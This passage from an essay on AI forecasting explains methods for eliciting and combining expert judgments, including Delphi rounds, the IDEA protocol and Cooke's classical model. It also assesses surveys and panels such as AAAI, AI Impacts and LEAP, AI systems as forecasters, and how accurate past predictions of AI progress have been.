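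The 2023 project included no questions about combinations of answers, so its results can't show how participants would react to several surprises at once. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, but this was so laborious that they didn't ask the experts. Ana and Tom could manage the four combinations for two cruxes, which would be enough to show whether they were counting the same evidence twice.

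A pair may also divide the problem so differently that neither cares about the other's cruxes. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing the other person's breakdown and filling in your own probabilities. Ana could take Tom's list of what AI still lacks and estimate when each item will arrive. If her answer came out far below 70%, she would have found either an error in her forecast or something missing from his list.

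The most basic weakness is that people may not change their forecasts as they said they would. In 2023, concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would change their forecasts very little, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the policy response to AI. People can also move less than they predicted, if they lose on a crux they named and then find a reason why it didn't count. Ana and Tom should write down their conditional forecasts now, make new ones soon after the answer is known, and explain any difference.

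Such a check is already possible for one of the 2023 questions, which was whether AI would solve at least one of several famous mathematics problems by 2030, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 appears to settle the question as a yes, more than three years early. In 2023, the median concerned participant said a yes would mean a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the median skeptic said 0.12%. The institute could now ask all 22 participants for new forecasts and compare them with their 2023 forecasts.

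## Questioning expert panels and combining their answers

Opponents can learn why they disagree by debating, but they can't learn how common each view is among experts. Writers on both sides cite expert surveys as evidence of that, but a survey's headline figure depends heavily on whom the organizers invited, how they worded the question and how they combined the answers. Researchers in other fields have worked on these problems for decades, and three of their methods suit a panel on the paradigm dispute.

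### Delphi rounds

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions on which hard data are scarce. Panelists never meet, and only the facilitator knows who gave which answer. An organizer could use the method to ask how likely the current paradigm is to reach an agreed goal by 2040.

1. Each panelist privately gives a probability and the reasons for it.
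2. The facilitator sends everyone the median, the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and an anonymous summary of the reasons. Panelists outside that range explain why they differ.
3. Everyone answers again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, usually after two to four of them.
4. The facilitator reports the final median and the remaining spread.

Anonymity guards against deference and stubbornness. If Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei sat on an open panel, some members would follow one or the other, and both would find it hard to back down in public. In a Delphi round, panelists would judge LeCun's argument about the physical world without his name on it, and he could revise his estimate without embarrassment.

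The method's weakness is that people may drift toward the median just because it is the median. If answers of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70% become 15%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the panel looks more certain, but its members may have learned nothing. The organizer can check by asking each person who changed their answer which argument persuaded them. The spread matters as much as the median, because a median of 30% could come from a panel that agrees on about 30% or from one split evenly between 5% and 55%.

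### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) during a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored in the early 2010s. Members of an IDEA panel talk to one another, unlike members of a Delphi panel.

1. **Investigate.** Each panelist studies the question alone, then gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best estimate, in that order.
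2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names. Panelists compare evidence and clear up ambiguities, but they don't try to reach a consensus.
3. **Estimate.** Each panelist privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, often with a simple average.

Asking for the extremes first guards against overconfidence, because panelists have to think of reasons for both a low number and a high one before settling on an estimate. Giving the second answer privately limits group pressure. The discussion helps reveal when panelists are answering different questions, which written summaries can easily miss. If one person counts reasoning models as part of the current paradigm and another doesn't, a few minutes of conversation will probably bring that out.

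### Cooke's classical model

In Delphi and IDEA, panelists' answers count equally unless the organizer decides otherwise. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting panelists by how well they answer test questions. The organizer knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the panelists don't.

For each test question, an expert gives three numbers: a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions. The table shows two imaginary experts who each answered ten questions about AI, such as the longest task a model would complete by the end of the year.

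| Where the truth fell | Expected, out of 10 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low value and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the high value | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy score | | 0.68 | 0.002 |

To get the accuracy score, the organizer first measures how far the observed shares, sᵢ, are from the expected shares, pᵢ:

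I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probabilities in the last row. Expert B was overconfident, since the truth fell outside B's range six times out of ten.

Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the accuracy score times the information score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff. Even if there were no cutoff and B's information score were three times A's, B would get less than 1% of the total weight.

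Cooke's model weights experts by how well they answer test questions, so a Turing Award earns no weight by itself. Its weakness in this dispute is that skill on the test questions may not carry over to the real one. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether language models can ever learn on the job. Test questions about household robots or about models learning after release would be closer to the skeptics' claims than questions about chip sales.

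### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Most were academics, and about half were in North America. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Paradigm skeptics probably cite this figure more than any other.

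This is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling at the time, but it is much less useful as a forecast, because we don't know what probability any of the 76% who chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" had in mind. Suppose the other 24% would all have put the chance of success at 60%. If "unlikely" and "very unlikely" meant 5% to everyone who chose them, the average across all 475 respondents would be about 18%. The average would be about 30% if the words meant 20%, and about 45% if they meant 40%.

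The question also had no deadline, so a respondent who thought scaling would never work and one who thought it would take two centuries could both give the same answer. It didn't cover how soon a successor might arrive, either. In the earlier formula, it was relevant to s, the chance that the current paradigm gets there, but not to n, the chance that something else gets there in time. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "current AI approaches" covered, when reasoning models were only months old.

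A panel could easily correct these problems. It would define what counts as the current paradigm and what counts as transformative capability, then ask each member for the probability of reaching that capability by 2030, 2040 and 2060, first with the current paradigm and then with AI of any kind.

### AI Impacts and the effect of wording

AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for dates and probabilities in very similar surveys in October 2023 and December 2024. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those it contacted.

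The survey randomly gave respondents one of two descriptions of full automation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was instead about machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it came out 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. Some respondents may have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as responsibility or a client's trust. Even so, quoting either year alone would misrepresent when researchers expect full automation.

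The form in which people are asked to answer also affects their answers. When AI Impacts asked for the probability of automation by certain years, the answers implied later dates than when it asked for the year at which the probability would reach 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. One of the institute's researchers thinks this problem is specific to measuring very small probabilities. That seems right, but some paradigm skeptics do give very small probabilities, so an organizer should ask the question both ways.

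### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best current source of numbers is LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned every month since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

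LEAP has useful features of both Delphi and IDEA panels, though it is neither. Its members explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The institute also asked them to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. Most of LEAP's questions have answers anyone can check, so an organizer could eventually use those questions as test questions for Cooke's model.

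LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

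| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a majority vote for AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

If the vote does happen, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. People who quote 2050 as the panel's date for AGI leave out this condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the vote happens at all gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

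The 80% also doesn't contradict the AAAI's 76%. LEAP asked about AGI built by any method in the rest of the century, while the AAAI asked about scaling current approaches, so someone could consistently answer 95% to LEAP and "very unlikely" to the AAAI. LEAP also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which bears more directly on the paradigm, but the institute's highlights from the wave focus mostly on dates and effects.

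Another question in the same wave comes close to the definition of transformative AI. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it about 32%.

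Those figures are well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the experts' dates imply. AI could transform the world without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI, so the answers may be consistent. But the institute reported averages for the scale and medians for AGI, and a few very high answers can pull up an average without moving the median.

The next two waves asked panelists to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid case, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress.

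In the tenth wave, run in June and July, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Those economies grew about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. So even when they imagine AI matching the best humans by 2030, most experts don't expect explosive growth twenty years later. Many of them seem closer on this point to diffusion skeptics like Narayanan and Kapoor than to *AI 2027*.

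LEAP's first three waves gave little support to the common belief that economists doubt AI and industry staff believe in it. The institute compared the expert groups in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The large differences were between individuals. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

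### A predicted vote that became a probability

LEAP's first report contained an error that shows how easily a headline can change the meaning of a panel's answer. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute then asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

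The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If q is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't, then:

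Expected share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Very different beliefs lead to the same answer.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 17% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 23% |

Only the middle row matches the institute's headline, and it requires a panel that votes unanimously and is never wrong. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Barnfield et al. note that converting vote shares into chances of winning with any precision requires knowing how much the vote-share estimates vary.

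The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored this question by squared error, which rewards reporting the expected share. If it had used absolute error, the best answer for someone with the beliefs in the top row would have been 17%, because they think that share is by far the most likely.

A reader spotted the mistake within days. The institute at first agreed only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" of the three, and one of its researchers defended treating the answers as probabilities. A second critic then worked through the mathematics and raised the error with the institute, which corrected all three passages in early December. The report now gives the 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. The institute maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions,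 and the second critic accepted this.

The correction fixed the text but left the data unchanged. The question came with three and a half pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability. Others probably did the same, so nobody knows how to interpret the average.

The critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The first critic thought this was far too optimistic for a slow case and suspected that it pushed answers upward. The institute replied that a panelist who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some people thought it had already happened.

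The institute had a good reason for asking about votes, since a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored unless someone decides whether it happened. The second critic suggested asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for the chance that it would win the most votes. The AGI question in the eighth wave was closer to this because it asked for the probability of a majority, but it still measures belief about a future vote. Suppose a panelist thinks AGI is 75% likely, and that the panel would declare it 95% of the time if it had arrived and 35% of the time if it hadn't. That panelist should answer 80%.

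### Who answers, and when

A panel's average forecast depends on who is on the panel, so it can change without anyone learning anything. Suppose scaling advocates give the current paradigm a 60% chance of success and skeptics give it 10%. A panel of 70% skeptics and 30% advocates averages 25%, and reversing those proportions raises the average to 45%.

Organizers usually balance their panels by profession, but LEAP's results suggest that this does little, since forecasts hardly differ between professions. For the paradigm dispute, it would be better to ask each panelist at the start which view they lean toward, and to publish each camp's answers alongside the combined ones. The panel also needs people who have worked with the newest systems. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Employees of these companies may have seen models that outsiders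 haven't, but their employers profit if scaling works.

The date of a forecast matters more in AI than in most subjects. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so that forecast is now about something that has already happened.

A survey can go out of date before it closes. In the eighth wave, panelists predicted the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey ended, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

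Asking the same people again is the best remedy. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the Technological Richter Scale, and its superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute compared only the 264 panelists who had answered both times, so the change can't come from new members. This check isn't possible with two surveys of different people, like those of AI Impacts.

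### AI systems as panelists

Neutral experts on this question are hard to find, so an organizer might want to put AI forecasters on the panel. They have no careers to protect and can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. Whether they belong on the panel depends on how well they forecast on different kinds of questions.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that automatically generates new questions about future events, so that models can't have seen the answers in training. Superforecasters were clearly ahead at first. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In Cassi's system, language models search for recent information and make several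 forecasts, which another model combines.

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, where looking up past frequencies helps a lot. The rest come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events that require judgment. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions too.

Calling the systems "indistinguishable" from superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling them equally accurate. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, so the data fit equal accuracy well. The values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real gap more plausible. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares people and machines on different questions and adjusts statistically for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters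 for the fall of 2026.

Before the July result, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had objected to the old human baseline, the many data-heavy questions, and the many attempts developers get. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are reasonable. If 20 independent systems each had a 5% chance of matching the superforecasters by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. Good Judgment also argued that superforecasters were far ahead on market questions, with an error score of 0.40 against 0.59 for the best AI system, but that argument no longer held after the July result.

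Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the baseline problem by having people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on December 1 that a team of ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though professionals still took the top four individual places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) described another Metaculus contest in which AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

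So the dissent is narrower than the headlines suggest. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are about as accurate as small groups of excellent human forecasters, but a panel on the paradigm dispute would mostly ask these systems questions that take longer to resolve.

Finding cruxes depends on conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark was a few months away.

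Causal questions are harder still. Suppose a system predicts that AGI by 2035 is unlikely if investment in AI halves by 2028. That may be because less money slows research, or because investors would pull out only if the technology had already disappointed them. Nobody can rerun history to find out which reason matters more. Alexander describes the institute's workaround, which uses the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, play it many times and compare the outcomes with the AI system's predictions.

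**Questions about AI itself.** Both human and AI forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026) found this for human forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

**Long-range questions.** No AI system has been forecasting long enough to have a record on questions ten or twenty years out. People have little record at that range either, and we can't tell which forecasters to trust about 2045 from their scores on next month's events.

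Several AI forecasters are also not several independent opinions. On 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. For k forecasters instead of two, the earlier formula for the error variance of an average becomes:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

The average of three models has 85% of the variance of one model, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes all good forecasters wrong together. But the models also learn from much the same text, which includes years of argument between the two camps, and the companies that train them have a stake in the scaling view.

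Combining forecasts still helps within a single system. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in fall 2025 used this technique. But adding weak forecasters makes the combined forecast worse. In the Metaculus results Wilson reported, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best nearly matched them.

An organizer who wants AI forecasters on a paradigm panel could therefore choose a few with strong records and count them together as one panelist. The organizer should hide their answers until the human panelists have given their first estimates, because the humans may otherwise copy them. The AI forecasters' conditional forecasts also need the same consistency check that the organizers of the 2023 project applied to people's.

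## How accurate forecasting panels have been on AI progress

An organizer who has chosen a panel and a way of combining its answers still has to decide how far to trust the result. Several kinds of panel have made AI forecasts that people can now check. They have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but they expected too much on some other questions.

### The 2022 tournament

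The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included many questions with early deadlines. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts on 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of these had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

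AI progress surprised both groups. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
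| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The ratios in the last column are likelihood ratios. They compare how well the two groups anticipated each result. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

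2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress would then be 98% sure it was the experts.

But the four results weren't independent, because better language models would make all of them more likely. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500. Neither group would have given a probability that low if asked about all four together. A superforecaster who learned in 2022 that AI would soon do very well on MATH would surely have raised the 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad.

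At the other extreme, all four results could be the same surprise measured four times. The evidence should then count only once, at the typical ratio of about 2.8 (the fourth root of 65). Someone starting at even odds would end up 74% sure.

The true value is between 2.8 and 65 because the results are only partly correlated. For example, a model can get the right final answer to a contest problem but be unable to write the full proofs that the Olympiad requires. As a rough correction, we can treat four results with an average correlation of ρ as 4 / (1 + 3ρ) independent results.

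| Correlation between results | Equivalent independent results | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the experts, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 74% |

We don't know the correlation, but 0.5 seems more plausible than zero, and a correlation of 0.5 would make the evidence about 5 to 1. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, which could move the ratio either way.

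### Why this doesn't favor a side in the paradigm dispute

The organizers recruited people for their expertise or their forecasting records, not for their views on the current paradigm, so it doesn't follow that the experts defend scaling or that the superforecasters are paradigm skeptics.

Knowledge of recent news explains part of the difference. In July 2022, a language model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the superforecasters' early forecasts for 2024 gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, apparently because they had missed this result. The experts may simply have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

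When the organizers asked about transformative AI directly, both groups gave it a much lower probability than a model that used their own forecasts. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 16%, as *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports. When the two groups' tournament forecasts of quantities such as computing costs went into an Epoch AI model that estimates the arrival of transformative AI from trends in computation, the results were 53% and 65%.

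The group that expects faster progress has also changed since then. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions suggest one reason the experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over. On two of them, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and both groups expected too much. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected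 machines to capture 0.32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their lead on the AI benchmarks may reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI. If AI progress stalled, that optimism would make their forecasts worse.

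Individual participants in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but not two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula.

The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change fast, so this result doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the panel on AI. It does suggest that any panel should publish a trend forecast next to its own and be able to explain any difference between the two.

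The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter. A modest relationship could still exist, because accuracy on 38 questions is an imprecise measure of skill, which pulls the correlation toward zero. But we can't use these scores to decide whose view of the long run to trust.

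More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about specific milestones since 2016, so some of the older predictions can now be checked. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys on the same 32 milestones. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. Six milestones came earlier than their median date, and six came later or were already overdue. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

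The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. Some had already been reached when the survey went out, such as playing poker at a championship level. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

The count of nine to zero is somewhat unfair, because Alexander was writing before 2024, the earliest median date in the 2022 survey, so no milestone could have been late yet. But the researchers were poor at predicting which milestones would come first. The correlation between the order they expected and what AI achieved was only 0.1 to 0.2.

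Alexander suspects that people without a detailed model of the future choose a distance that sounds reasonable, so that the event is always "about ten years away". If the researchers had only done this, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If nothing had changed their minds, the dates would have stayed the same. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. On this account, the 2016 researchers did well partly by luck, because AI happened to reach the medium-hard milestones after about as many years as they had guessed.

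*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date by which researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys gave researchers a good reason to revise, but a forecast that can change this much in a year is a poor basis for confident plans.

The December 2024 survey that AI Impacts presents in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* already contains one large forecasting error. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution by AI agents to one of these problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

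### LEAP's record so far

LEAP is newer, but AI has already reached several of the levels that its median expert expected years from now.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
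| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published a solution by AI agents in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) are the clearest error. AI passed the level expected for 2030 more than three years early.

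The programming result is harder to interpret. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that GPT-5.2's 33% showed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total. The question also counts only the best score by any model, so lucky runs push the result up and unlucky ones don't offset them. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so the forecast was probably too low even allowing for luck.

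The panel seems to have expected time horizons to grow more slowly than they were growing. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied doubling about every seven months, but the Mythos preview doubled the record within three weeks. Todd, a panel member, predicted 6 hours, which implies doubling about every four months. In October, he thought his forecast was on track.

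In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI has now published one, so the forecast looks good if we ignore the date. But if the chance was the same every year from 2025 to 2040, 60% overall implies about 6% a year, and only about a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026.

The panelists had little history to guide them because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Problems, as the institute's interviewer remarked in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. That question required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it may resolve well after the AI finds the solution.

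LEAP's misses probably make the panel look worse than it is. If AI in 2026 passes the level the panel forecast for 2030, we know immediately that the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a 2030 forecast was too high until 2030. Even a perfectly calibrated panel would therefore look too pessimistic at first.

Questions that have reached their deadline are a fairer test. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That forecast was also too low, but by much less than the mathematics forecasts.

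### The 2025 forecasting survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers for forecasts about the end of that year. Epoch AI scored the answers from the 421 participants. Most had fairly little experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
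|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
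| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most benchmarks and showed no clear bias. Four of the five results were above the forecast, but at least four would be above it 19% of the time if each result were equally likely to fall above or below.

The final FrontierMath forecast of 40% was accurate largely because later respondents could take into account OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that the median forecast from people who answered before o3's result was already too low by the end of 2024.

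Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold from Epoch's estimate, whereas tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

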